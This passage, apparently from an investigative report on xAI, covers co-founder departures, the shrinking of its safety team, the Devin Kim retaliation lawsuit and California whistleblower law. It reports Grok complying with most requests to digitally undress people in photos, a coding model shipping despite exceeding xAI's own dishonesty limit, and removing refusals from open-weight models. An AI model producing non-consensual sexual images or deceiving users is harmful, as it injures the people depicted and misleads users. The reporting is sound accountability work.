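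He wants individuals to eventually have the same control. Someone might tell a model to speak more casually, and the model would adjust its own weights and keep speaking that way. He conceded that this is "not really possible today". He also wants River to train its own models and give the weights away.

Babuschkin presents all this as a matter of who controls AI. He told General Catalyst that these models were trained on everything humanity had written, so everyone should benefit from them. He also expects a divide between extremely capable closed systems, which only governments and large corporations could use, and open models for everyone else. River can count as a safety project for someone who worries most about a few companies controlling a superintelligence.

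Other safety researchers would see it as a risk. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, and users can train away the model's refusals. That would be dangerous in a model with Grok 4's knowledge of virology. A model that keeps learning from its user is also hard to test, because a system card describes the model as it was when it was evaluated. But outsiders can examine an open model without permission.

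Babuschkin does not discuss these trade-offs in the edited interview, and the words "AI safety" do not appear in it. He mentions one security concern, that somebody might hide unwanted behaviours in a model's weights, while explaining why the United States needs better open models than China's. General Catalyst published the interview to celebrate its investment, so hard questions would have been out of place, and River may have safeguards that he does not mention.

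Babuschkin was as warm about xAI as he had been a year earlier, saying the team had done "some really powerful work with Grok on coding and advanced reasoning". He also said that working on Grok had made him realise that AI would change the world and that the big AI companies owned and controlled it. This is the closest he has come to criticising xAI, since he did not exempt it from the remark. But the remark concerns ownership, and would apply equally to a large laboratory with excellent safety practices.

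### Protest or new work

The best evidence that xAI's neglect of safety drove Babuschkin out is when he left and what he chose to do next. He left after a summer of public failures, while the company's updated framework was three months overdue, and he knew the company's engineering from the inside. As chief engineer, he could have started supporting safety research by doing more of it at xAI. His plan to do it elsewhere may imply that he thought xAI was the wrong place for it.

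But it may not imply that. He had spent two and a half exhausting years running engineering for one laboratory, and funding many outside researchers is a different job. He had also left physics for DeepMind and DeepMind for OpenAI, each time because he thought the most exciting work was elsewhere. His post and his later account of how he came to start River both fit that pattern.

The explanation that Babuschkin left because new work attracted him is better supported than the idea that he left in protest, which has to be inferred from dates rather than from what he said and did. His record at xAI also counts against the idea that he was a long-frustrated safety advocate, though he could have defended the company in February and lost patience by August. His later career is weaker evidence about his motives, because people change their plans and his interest in safety in 2025 could have been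 sincere. Still, his largest known commitment since leaving xAI has been to River, a commercial AI company, and the safety research he promised to support has yet to appear in public.

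## What happened to xAI's own safety staff?

For most of 2025, the xAI safety team responsible for stopping Grok from causing serious harm had only two or three people. That figure comes from two people interviewed by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin for *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation published in early February 2026. By then, the team's leader and the heads of product safety and model behaviour had left. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led safety work, also left that February.

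### How small the team was

The team had to prevent major harms, such as someone using Grok to build cyberweapons. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. They gave no exact number, but even two dozen would be at least eight times as many as xAI had.

The comparison is a little unfair to xAI, which was far smaller than OpenAI. In March 2025 it had only about 300 employees besides its AI tutors. But how much testing a model needs depends on what it can do, and a model that outscores expert virologists needs the same tests whichever company makes it.

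xAI's safety staff had a lot to test. The company's December 2025 framework sorted risky behaviour into three groups: how easily users can abuse a model, for instance by jailbreaking it; bad tendencies, such as deceiving users; and abilities that can do good or harm, such as hacking. Each group needs its own tests, repeated for every new model, and xAI published model cards for four models between 20 August and 17 November 2025. Even with outside help on some of this work, a team of two or three would have struggled to keep up, which may be one reason the Grok 4 card came out six weeks late.

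The figure leaves out other people whose work affected safety, including xAI's leaders for product safety and model behaviour and X's separate safety teams for the social network. It covers only the group that dealt with the most serious risks, so it doesn't show how many people could have stopped Grok from digitally undressing strangers.

### Three departures in December 2025

*Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, a CNN article from early January 2026, named the three people who left. Vincent Stark was head of product safety. Norman Mu led the safety team for post-training and reasoning. Alex Chen led the post-training that shaped Grok's personality and behaviour.

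The three almost certainly announced their departures in early December 2025. Gold wrote that they did so on X in the weeks before the image scandal. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that three senior employees, whom they did not name, made such announcements in early December, and their roles in product safety, AI safety and model behaviour match. Some later accounts put the exits in February 2026, in the same week as Ba's, which cannot be right because CNN had reported all three a month earlier. Any of the three could have stayed for a while after the announcement.

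Mu had a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, and specialized in making AI systems robust. In February 2025, he described research on how well models follow their system prompts. He and his colleagues had found a "complexity wall" at about ten guardrails, beyond which models quickly became worse at following their instructions, even when users asked for nothing suspicious. The finding is awkward for xAI, which repeatedly repaired Grok that year by editing its prompt. Each new line may fix one problem, but a long list of rules eventually makes models follow all of them less reliably.

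In his farewell post, Mu called it a privilege to have led the safety team. He listed its milestones as the first official Risk Management Framework, the first model cards and the first rounds of safety training. He presumably meant the framework xAI published in August 2025, since the February version was a draft. He was evidently proud of documents that outside critics found weak. Both views are reasonable, because producing a company's first model cards is an achievement for a tiny team, even if the cards fall short of what other laboratories publish.

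None of the three is reported to have given a reason for leaving, and Mu's post, like Babuschkin's, was not a protest. But they were the people who would normally have dealt with a sudden surge of abusive images, and one began within weeks of their departures.

### How xAI loosened the guardrails

The guardrails on sexual material began to loosen long before December. Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, as well as people familiar with Musk's thinking, and obtained internal documents. Musk and xAI did not respond to their questions. CNN received only an automated email that read "Legacy Media Lies".

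In spring 2025, xAI asked its human data team, which oversees the AI tutors who label Grok's answers, to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with disturbing material, including sexual content. The waiver alone is weak evidence that xAI wanted Grok to produce such material, because people who train a model to refuse it may also have to look at it. The company's training instructions are better evidence. xAI had originally told staff on several teams to skip sexual content so that Grok would not learn to produce it, but it had changed that rule by the summer.

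One person who worked on the image generator was told that labelling AI-made nudes was now fine. From spring 2025 onwards, this person often saw requests to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. That figure is one person's impression of the requests they happened to see, but it suggests that Grok was undressing people for more than six months before the practice became a worldwide scandal. Another employee said the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations, some of which depicted sexual violence.

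Musk's commercial goals help to explain the change. After he left his government post in May 2025, he was constantly at xAI's offices, where he promoted a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to Grok. The instructions for Ani, the flirtatious companion, served the same goal by telling the character to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Boaz Barak had complained in July that the companions would encourage emotional dependence, and these instructions show that xAI wanted users to feel attached. Nolan relayed a Financial Times report that the companions had attracted less use than Musk expected.

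Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They also knew that X's usual method of identifying images of child abuse, comparing them with a database of known illegal pictures, would miss pictures that Grok had just edited. In June 2025, a post on X about Grok's willingness to undress women received more than 27 million views. Yet the safety teams at X had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact.

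According to Gold, The Information reported in November that X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety. A source told Gold that xAI might have stopped using Thorn and Hive, two outside services that detect child abuse images. Thorn confirmed that it no longer worked directly with X, and Hive did not reply. In December, xAI built its image editor into X and made it available to anyone with an account.

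A source with knowledge of xAI told Gold that Musk had been unhappy about "over-censoring" for a long time. A few weeks before the scandal, he met staff from several teams and "was really unhappy" about limits on Grok Imagine. Stark, Mu and Chen announced their departures around the time of this meeting. The source didn't say they left because of it, and nobody has reported whether they attended.

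Musk had a legitimate point about restrictions, because guardrails have drawbacks. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that a developer can check whether a picture contains children and make the model more cautious if it does. He acknowledged that such checks slow down the model, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. Those drawbacks are a poor reason to let strangers digitally undress a child in a photograph, though they might justify looser rules on swearing or fictional nudity.

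After the scandal, Musk said that Grok refused to produce anything illegal, but that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might occasionally have unexpected results, which the company would fix immediately. But accounts from inside xAI contradict him, describing users who made ordinary requests in plain language and usually got what they asked for.

### Two accounts of a "dead org"

The most damaging description of xAI's safety work came from the two anonymous former employees quoted earlier, who spoke to The Verge for *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), published on 13 February. One had left earlier in 2026, so he was at the company until at least the start of January. The other had left before Musk restructured xAI in February, and he may have been describing conditions in 2025.

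| | Left in early 2026 | Left before the restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work | "Safety is a dead org at xAI"; the safety team had been let go | "Zero safety whatsoever", in either the image model or the chatbot |
| Checks before release | Little beyond basic filters, such as those for child abuse material | Engineers sent changes straight to users, for a long time with no human review |
| Musk's part | Was in the company-wide group chat where many release decisions happened | Was trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he equated safety with censorship |
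| Competition | "Stuck in the catch-up phase" | "Everything is a catch-up" |

The man who left in early 2026 also complained that leaders disagreed about which features to prioritise and that infighting sometimes delayed work. The other man said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants."

Other evidence supports much of this. The Washington Post had reported before The Verge's article that the safety team was tiny and that warnings were ignored, although the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people. The claim that engineers released changes without review is consistent with the unapproved prompt edits and the "MechaHitler" code update of 2025.

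"Zero safety" is an exaggeration. xAI had tested several models for dangerous abilities and trained them to refuse criminal requests. A member of its staff told a user on 1 January that the team was looking into tighter guardrails, so someone was still working on them. Even the man who called safety a "dead org" mentioned filters. It is unclear what he meant by saying that the safety team had been "let go". Stark, Mu and Chen announced their own exits, but the company may still have pushed them out or dismissed the people who worked for them.

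He also said that Grok turned to sexual content partly because the safety team had gone. The dates don't fit that well, because xAI changed its training rules by the summer of 2025 and launched Ani that July, while Mu was still leading the team. More likely, the turn to sexual content came first, and losing the team made the results harder to control.

Field doesn't describe either man's job, so readers can't tell how much safety work the two saw for themselves. Their complaints about catching up with OpenAI suggest that the lack of safety wasn't their only grievance. The man who said there was no safety also said there was "almost zero risky bet" in xAI's products, so he wanted more ambition as well as more care.

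Musk's new structure did little to rebut them. He divided the company into four areas: the Grok chatbot and voice product, coding, the Imagine tool, and Macrohard, a project to have AI agents do the work of an entire software company. Field noticed that the organisation chart Musk shared showed no safety team. A chart of products might omit teams that serve all of them, but Musk left little doubt about his priorities when he told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

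### Is safety everyone's job?

Musk responded to the criticism by saying that safety is everyone's job at xAI, and he compared the company with Tesla and SpaceX. The idea is defensible, because a separate safety department can become a place where a company sends problems it does not intend to solve. The engineers who build a product also know it best and can prevent faults that a reviewer would find later or miss.

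xAI's own history gives this argument some support. The company had a safety team in July 2025, and it still released Grok 4 without a model card. It had one in August, when Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the limit on dishonesty. X had safety teams too, and their managers ignored them. A separate team without any power to delay a release is not much of a safeguard.

The comparison with cars and rockets is weaker. When a rocket explodes or a car's brakes fail, the product has plainly not done its job, so every engineer has a reason to prevent it. But Grok did what its user wanted when it undressed a woman in a photograph, and the person it harmed was a stranger who may never have used it. An engineer whose goal is to keep users active for longer, which is what Musk was measuring, has no comparable reason to notice her.

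Tesla and SpaceX also have outside checks, since government agencies and insurers crash-test cars and SpaceX needs a government licence to launch a rocket. Nobody outside xAI had to approve Grok 4 before its release. A company with so little outside scrutiny has more need of staff who look for faults.

A dedicated safety team can do work that is hard to divide among everyone. It can employ specialists, such as people who know how to test a model for help with biological weapons. It can run the same tests on each new model and notice when the results get worse. Its members can spend a week trying to break a product without falling behind on their own features. Colleagues also know whom to call. The X employees who could not work out which xAI team to contact had run into the obvious flaw in making safety everyone's job. If no particular person has to answer a warning, people can easily assume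 that someone else will.

Engineers can take care over their own work and still have a small group that checks it and can reject it. Musk's reply would be more convincing if he had named someone at xAI who could stop a release for safety reasons.

### Whether xAI has rebuilt the team

xAI did start hiring. After the image scandal, it tried to recruit more people for the AI safety team and advertised several new safety jobs, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. One was for a technical specialist who would build software to detect abuse, spam and threats to children. Another was for a manager to handle requests from the police and other authorities. These jobs respond directly to the January scandal, but they have little to do with Mu's work on how Grok learns to refuse dangerous requests.

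xAI's undated job advertisement for a *Manager, Safety Operations* has a similar emphasis. The manager would lead analysts who train Grok to enforce the company's terms of service and who act on content that breaks them. The advertisement also lists "minimizing existential risks" among the job's benefits. Moderating content is valuable, but it is an unlikely way to prevent human extinction, which would depend on studying what the most capable models might do if people lost control of them.

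xAI's public statements are more ambitious. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI says it tests for safety from pre-training through deployment and "actively" hires safety researchers. In its June 2026 framework, it promised to manage risks at various points during training and to keep monitoring models after their release. This work would occupy a substantial team.

The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI for its 2026 index, though it could have missed recent hires that xAI had not publicised. xAI has nevertheless continued to work on the safety of its products. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports safety improvements in Grok 4.7, which xAI's parent company launched.

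It is therefore unclear whether xAI has replaced the safety staff it lost in December 2025. The job advertisements show that the company wanted more safety staff, and the newer model cards show that someone is running tests. Neither shows how many people now do the work, who leads them, or whether they can delay a launch that Musk wants.

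## Was an engineer fired for raising safety concerns?

Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on Grok's post-training, claims that xAI fired him in September 2025 because he kept warning that the company was neglecting safety. He sued xAI and SpaceX on 9 June 2026. Unlike the two former employees who spoke anonymously to The Verge about xAI's lack of safety, Kim has made his accusations under his own name and in court, where xAI can contest them. So far, they are allegations from one side of the dispute.

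### What Kim alleges

Kim joined xAI in 2024 and was among the first members of its post-training team, according to *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a case summary that the California employment law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw published to attract clients. He led the team's tooling and research infrastructure, the software researchers use to shape how Grok answers and what it refuses. He had previously worked on safety at Scale AI, which supplies training data to other AI companies. He led a project there to produce data for systems that detect harmful content, according to Mint's *Former xAI engineer claims he was fired for raising safety concerns*.

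Kim says he repeatedly warned xAI's leaders that Grok lacked adequate safeguards against discrimination, misinformation and answers that could help someone build weapons. In the complaint, quoted by Claims Journal, his lawyers wrote that the company's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would break the law, "from fomenting discrimination to proliferating weapons of mass destruction". Press accounts of the complaint do not date these warnings, so it is unclear whether Kim anticipated or repeated the criticisms that Boaz Barak and others had published by August 2025.

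xAI's own test results make the warning about weapons reasonable, whenever Kim gave it, since Grok 4 far outscored human experts in virology.

Kim's lawyers argue that Grok "proved Mr. Kim right" about discrimination when it called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. He then worked on re-evaluating the model's political bias and discriminatory tendencies. The incident only partly supports him, since xAI traced it to old code outside the language model. xAI's lawyers could also argue that any weakness in Grok's refusals came from post-training, where Kim held a senior job. Kim might answer that he ran the tools and did not decide what to train.

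Kim's most specific allegation is that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, misrepresented aspects of "Grok Code 1" to avoid testing that European Union law required. The model is almost certainly the programming model that xAI released in August 2025 as Grok Code Fast 1. According to the complaint, Ba indicated that he would "rather release an unsafe model than a poor-performing one", and Musk "ultimately had to intervene".

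The EU's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models on 2 August, a few weeks before the release. It requires developers of the most capable models to test them for large-scale risks. Models fall into that group partly because of the computing power used to train them, so a company could try to avoid the tests by describing a model as smaller or less capable than it is. Press accounts of the complaint do not explain what Ba allegedly misrepresented, or to whom. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* refers to "metrics" and mandatory auditing, while Mint refers to aspects of the model and testing.

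They also don't explain what Musk did when he intervened. xAI tested the model but kept offering it to users even though its dishonesty score exceeded the company's own limit. If Musk intervened to make sure somebody tested the model, he did not make xAI act on the result.

Kim was due to present his findings to xAI's leaders in the week of 15 September 2025. Financial Express reports that he also planned to recommend structural changes. Kim says that before he could give the talk, Ba called him into his office and told him they should "go [their] separate ways". Mint dates the conversation to September but reports that Kim worked at xAI until October, possibly because his employment formally ended a few weeks after the meeting.

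The timing suggests a motive, since firing Kim kept him from telling the leadership something Ba may not have wanted it to hear. But Kim says he had complained repeatedly, and Ba had apparently tolerated it until then. A dispute over Kim's performance or projects could also have led to his firing that week. There is no sign that he was fired as part of that month's layoffs of AI tutors. Messages between Ba and his colleagues from early September would be much better evidence of the motive than the timing is.

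### Whom Kim blames

Kim blames Ba and largely exonerates Musk. He says Musk ordered the company to follow the law and put proper safety testing in place. According to Kim, Ba defied those orders, rejected the safeguards Kim proposed, and then retaliated to "silence his repeated complaints about AI safety and biases". When Kim argued for more caution, Ba allegedly told him, "AI will kill us all anyway."

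A person who seriously believed that might see no point in safety work. The comment could also have been a grim joke to end an argument, and it is hard to tell without the rest of the conversation. The alleged remark about preferring an unsafe model is more damaging, because Ba was in a position to make that choice.

Reporters had described Ba very differently when he left in February 2026. Oreskovic (2026), in *Musk reorgs xAI after X-odus*, wrote that he had led xAI's research and safety teams, and Nolan described his role similarly. That role alone does not show that xAI lost its most senior advocate for safety when Ba left, because if Kim is right, he was holding safety back.

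Ba's job contained a conflict even if he did nothing wrong, because leading research means producing more capable models quickly and leading safety sometimes means delaying them. When the same person does both jobs, nobody of equal rank argues for the delay. The Financial Times reported tensions at xAI over demands for better models around the time Ba left, which suggests he was under pressure from above to put performance first.

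Some evidence weighs against the claim that Ba rejected safety mechanisms. In the last weeks before Kim's dismissal, while Ba was in charge of safety, xAI published its first full Risk Management Framework and its first model cards. Ba may have opposed them and been overruled, but the company did not reject every safety mechanism that summer.

Kim's description of Musk is harder to reconcile with the accounts of anonymous sources, who told The Verge and CNN that Musk equated safety with censorship and was unhappy about limits on Grok's image generator.

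The accounts are partly compatible. Musk could have wanted tests for biological weapons and compliance with the law while hating restrictions on rude or sexual content, and xAI's frameworks make roughly the same distinction. The meeting where he reportedly complained about the image generator also took place after Kim left. An owner gives up little by ordering compliance with the law unless he also accepts a later release or a weaker product, and other former employees remember Musk demanding speed.

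Kim may also have good legal reasons to present Musk this way. Saying that he was carrying out the owner's orders makes him look loyal and the supervisor who fired him look insubordinate. It would also embarrass xAI to argue that Kim's safety work was unwanted if Musk had asked for it. Kim may still be right about Musk, but his praise is weaker evidence than it would be from someone without a legal case.

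### What the company and Ba have said

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment on the lawsuit, and Financial Express reported that neither had commented formally. Press accounts of the case include no reply from Ba either. He now works as an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Toronto. Kim sued the two companies and not Ba, so Ba does not have to file an answer of his own, although either side could call him as a witness.

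Companies often decline to comment on lawsuits, especially in the week of a share offering, so their silence is weak evidence of who is right. The case is *Kim v. X.AI Corp.*, number 26CV495445, in the Superior Court in Santa Clara County. Kim seeks compensation, punitive damages (extra money meant to punish the defendant) and a declaration that the companies acted unlawfully. No ruling or settlement appears to have been reported.

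### What Kim stands to gain

Kim has money at stake. He says he forfeited equity when Ba fired him. Startup employees usually earn their shares over several years and lose the unearned ones if they leave early. Shares in xAI became much more valuable after SpaceX took over the company and prepared to go public, so being fired in September 2025 could have cost Kim a lot of money.

Kim sued on the Tuesday before SpaceX's share offering, which was due on Friday 12 June. Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026) reported that the offering was expected to raise about $75 billion, the most in history. The timing put the companies under pressure, because a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to settle an embarrassing case. Kim was not about to run out of time, since California generally allows at least two years for such claims. But someone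 who sincerely thinks a company is dangerous would also want investors to hear about it before they buy.

Kim also has a professional interest in the claim that he was fired for raising safety concerns, because it is good publicity for his new employer, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of AI. Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced his appointment on 2 June, a week before he sued.

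The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, advised xAI on safety and was still doing so in February 2026. He probably knew people at xAI who could tell him how Kim had behaved there, so the appointment is a small point in Kim's favour. But it also gives Kim a reason to be gentle with Musk, who had been on good terms with Kim's new employer. In July 2025, Hendrycks publicly insisted that xAI did evaluate its models for dangerous capabilities. His statement and Kim's complaint can both be true, because a company can run tests and still refuse to act on the results.

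These interests are good reasons to wait for evidence, but they do not make the allegations false. Almost anyone who sues a former employer wants money, and a safety specialist who loses his job will probably look for another safety job. Kim has also taken a risk, because xAI can question him under oath and search his messages for anything that contradicts him.

### What his farewell left out

Kim posted a cordial farewell in October 2025, a few weeks after the meeting at which he says Ba fired him. The following June, the Center for AI Safety wrote that he "joins CAIS from xAI" and described his work on Grok, without mentioning a dismissal or dispute. In his own statement, Kim said that AI could benefit society profoundly and that this "depends on getting safety right". A week later he accused xAI of firing him for expressing similar views.

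If Kim's account is accurate, a friendly farewell does not mean that an employee left willingly or had no complaints about safety. Most of xAI's co-founders posted equally warm farewells when they left. Any of them could have had a similar dispute, but Kim's case is not evidence that they did.

xAI could draw the opposite conclusion and argue that the friendly post was sincere, and that Kim found his grievance later, when the shares were worth more. A farewell post is poor evidence for either side. People write them for future employers and former colleagues, often while they are still negotiating over money, and Kim may not yet have spoken to a lawyer.

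### Contracts and equity

People who leave an AI company may have signed a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids them to criticise it. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees to sign one or risk losing equity they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after it became public. Someone with most of his wealth in a startup's shares would think hard before refusing to sign, and if he did sign, outsiders would not know why he was silent.

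xAI does not publish its contracts with staff, so it is unclear whether it has used similar terms. Kim's lawsuit does not settle the question, because he may have left without signing a severance agreement, or his lawyers may think that any such clause cannot stop a claim of retaliation.

Companies can also keep a dispute quiet by requiring private arbitration, in which a hired decision-maker replaces the court. This may have happened at xAI. Responding in October 2025 to a lawsuit in which xAI accused it of stealing trade secrets, OpenAI (2025) stated that a senior finance employee had left xAI because he refused to "engage in or tolerate the unlawful activity he observed", and that he had recently filed a demand for arbitration. OpenAI was defending itself against xAI, so it had a reason to describe his departure in a way that made xAI look bad. The allegation is also not about AI safety.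 But it shows that a former employee can accuse xAI of breaking the law without the public hearing about it from him.

xAI's promise in its February 2025 draft framework, that staff could report breaches anonymously and without retaliation, is of limited use to someone like Kim, who complained openly to the man who could fire him.

Such a promise is also hard for outsiders to evaluate. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI, of the seven companies it graded, had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that OpenAI had done so only after the scandal over its non-disparagement clauses. Employees at the other six could read their company's policy internally, but outsiders could not check whether it covered safety complaints, who would investigate them, or what would happen if the accused was a co-founder.

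### What California law protects

Kim is relying on California's law against retaliation. The main provision, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, protects an employee who reports a suspected violation to the government, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee does not have to be right, as long as he or she had reasonable cause to believe that what was reported was illegal.

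The burden of proof also helps employees. Kim must show that his complaints probably contributed to his dismissal. If he does, xAI must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate reasons.

An AI system can be dangerous without being illegal, which is a difficulty for Kim. Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw describes section 1102.5 as covering threats to public health or safety, but the text refers to violations of state or federal statutes and of local, state or federal rules. In the summer of 2025, no American law required a company to test a chatbot for help with biological weapons before releasing it. Hateful posts are also usually legal in the United States. This is probably why Kim's lawyers wrote that xAI's neglect of safety virtually guaranteed "unlawful acts", not just harmful ones.

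Kim's clearest example of lawbreaking has a similar problem, because it concerns the EU's AI Act and section 1102.5 does not mention European law. His lawyers could argue that misleading a regulator or customers about a model also breaks an American law, but they would have to identify that law. His second claim, for wrongful discharge, may give them more options. An employee can win such a claim by showing that the dismissal violated an important public policy, though California's courts expect that policy to come from a constitution, statute or regulation.

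SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, partly fills this gap. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, about two weeks after Kim's planned presentation, so it came too late to help him.

| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| In force in September 2025 | Yes | No |
| Whom it protects | Employees in general | Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
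| What the employee must have reasonable cause to believe | The employer is breaking a law or regulation | The developer's work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or the developer is breaking SB 53 |
| Whom the employee can tell | A government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague who can investigate | The state's attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a colleague in a safety role who can investigate |
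| Anonymous reporting inside the company | Not required | Required at large developers |

Under SB 53, an employee who reports that a model could help someone carry out a biological attack no longer needs to identify a law the company has broken. A developer also cannot use a contract to prevent protected reports, so a non-disparagement clause could not stop a safety researcher from going to the attorney general. The law does not protect a post on X or a newspaper interview in the same way. Large developers must also send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who reports a danger through the anonymous channel.

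However, the protection covers only violations of SB 53 itself and catastrophic risks, which the law defines by mass casualties or very large financial damage. Kim's warning about weapons might qualify, but his work on Grok's political bias would not. A complaint about users undressing strangers would qualify only if it showed that the company had broken SB 53.

It might not have covered Kim. He built the tools for post-training, and xAI could argue that assessing catastrophic risks was not his job. With such a small safety team, xAI might have very few employees who clearly qualify.

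## What other reasons did people have to leave?

Devin Kim blames his dismissal on his warnings about safety, but people at xAI had many other reasons to leave. Musk reorganised the company, dismissed some of its staff and complained that it was losing to competitors. Employees worked very long hours. The SpaceX takeover gave them shares they could sell, and rivals were offering them jobs.

### Reorganisation and dismissal

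Musk said that xAI had outgrown some of its people. After Wu and Ba announced their exits in February 2026, he told staff that some people are "better suited for the early stages of a company", according to Geo News' *Elon Musk explains reason behind recent xAI exits*. He also posted on X about "parting ways with some people" in a reorganisation "a few days ago", which Geo News took to mean that the exits were not voluntary. The timing partly supports this, because it puts the reorganisation at about the day Wu left. Musk may have changed or abolished Wu's job before Wu resigned. But Musk named nobody, and other researchers had left in the same weeks.

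Musk also had a reason to present the exits as his own decision. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares, and investors would probably worry less if he was removing staff than if his best people were choosing to leave. He told employees that xAI did not need those who had left, according to Briefly's *Elon Musk holds xAI all-hands meeting after a wave of staff departures*. But a month later he apologised on X to the "many talented people" the company had turned down in the past, and its recruiters went back to some of them with better offers, which looks more like a response to a staff shortage than part of a planned reduction.

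Musk gave a harsher explanation on 12 March, when he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations (Bloomberg Law). *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (Babu, 2026) relays the Financial Times' account that, as part of the rebuilding, Musk brought in "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla, who audited xAI and dismissed several employees whose work they considered inadequate. Musk was also unhappy with xAI's coding tools. Two people familiar with the decision said that he blamed Guodong Zhang for them and took away his main duties, after which Zhang told colleagues he was leaving.

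This is the clearest report of Musk pushing out a co-founder. The reported complaint was about code, not the scandal over sexualised images, although Zhang ran the image team.

The evidence on the other ten is thinner.

| Co-founder | Did Musk push him out? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Probably not | Went straight back to OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | Probably not | Left a year before the reorganisation, on good terms |
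| Igor Babuschkin | Probably not | Announced his own plans; Musk thanked him |
| Greg Yang | Probably not | Was ill and stayed on as an adviser |
| Tony Wu | Unclear | Wrote that he had resigned, but Musk's post followed within two days |
| Jimmy Ba | Unclear | Reported tensions over the models' performance |
| Toby Pohlen | Unclear | Had led a major project for only a few weeks |
| Zihang Dai | Possibly | Left in the same week as Zhang, during the cuts |
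| Guodong Zhang | Probably | Reportedly lost his main duties first |
| Manuel Kroiss | Unknown | Was helping to lead the reorganisation in February |
| Ross Nordeen | Unknown | No reported reason |

Musk's remark about the early stages of a company does not explain some of these departures well. Observer reported in February that Zhang and Kroiss were helping to lead the reorganisation, so Musk had apparently chosen them for the next stage, but both had left by the end of March. Pohlen had only just taken charge of Macrohard, the AI-agent project, which xAI reportedly paused after he left, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*.

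It can also be hard to tell a resignation from a dismissal. When Musk concentrates on a problem, he either fires people or "makes their lives so miserable they quit", according to Wayt, in *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover*. A manager who resigns the day after losing his team can truthfully write that he resigned. The upheaval may also have driven out people Musk wanted to keep, since staff complained that it was damaging morale.

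Reorganisation is therefore a strong explanation for Zhang's exit and a plausible one for several others in 2026, but it does little to explain the departures of 2024 and 2025.

### Trailing the competition

Researchers who join an AI laboratory usually hope to build the best model in the world, and xAI was often behind. The pressure to catch up was already intense in 2025. *Musk posedlý odplatou přichází o klíčové mozky*, a CzechCrunch article that draws on Financial Times interviews, describes improvised meetings day and night, sudden changes of strategy and ultimatums to catch up with OpenAI no matter what. One departing manager said Musk spent every moment thinking about how to destroy Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

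The same pressure is the most specific reported reason for Ba's exit. The Financial Times linked his departure to tensions in the technical team over demands for better models as Musk tried to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Two co-founders of Elon Musk’s xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026). It is unclear from the report whether Ba thought the demands were unreasonable or Musk thought Ba had failed to meet them.

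Musk set targets that xAI then missed. In early 2026 he admitted that Grok trailed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in coding but aimed to close the gap by mid-year, The Decoder reported. xAI hired two senior people from Cursor, a company that makes AI tools for programmers, and in August SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's owner. That month Musk told Cursor's staff that Grok was not the leader in its market and "desperately needs to catch up", according to The Information, as quoted by Gizmodo.

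xAI's finances were also poor. SpaceX's filing for its share offering showed that xAI and X together had an operating loss of $6.4 billion, twice their revenue of $3.2 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026). In May, Fortune (2026) published an estimate that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year, when Anthropic was on course for more than $40 billion.

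SpaceX found a better use for xAI's computers by renting them to those competitors. International Business Times UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* reports that xAI used less than half the capacity of Colossus, its Memphis data centre, in 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity it has promised. If the estimate of Grok's revenue was right, one month of that rent would exceed three years of Grok's sales.

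In August 2026 Musk renamed an engineers' group chat with hundreds of members "Sell compute because we can't compete", The New York Times reported on 23 November. He also threatened to dismiss anyone who wasted graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and called such waste "a betrayal of your team", according to TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*. Some engineers had to explain every week what they were working on and how much computing power it used. That November Mike Nicolls, the president of SpaceX's AI division, told staff that they were falling behind Anthropic. Musk responded to the Times report by saying the newspaper was "posting the obvious as 'news'". He did not explicitly deny renaming the chat, IBTimes UK noted.

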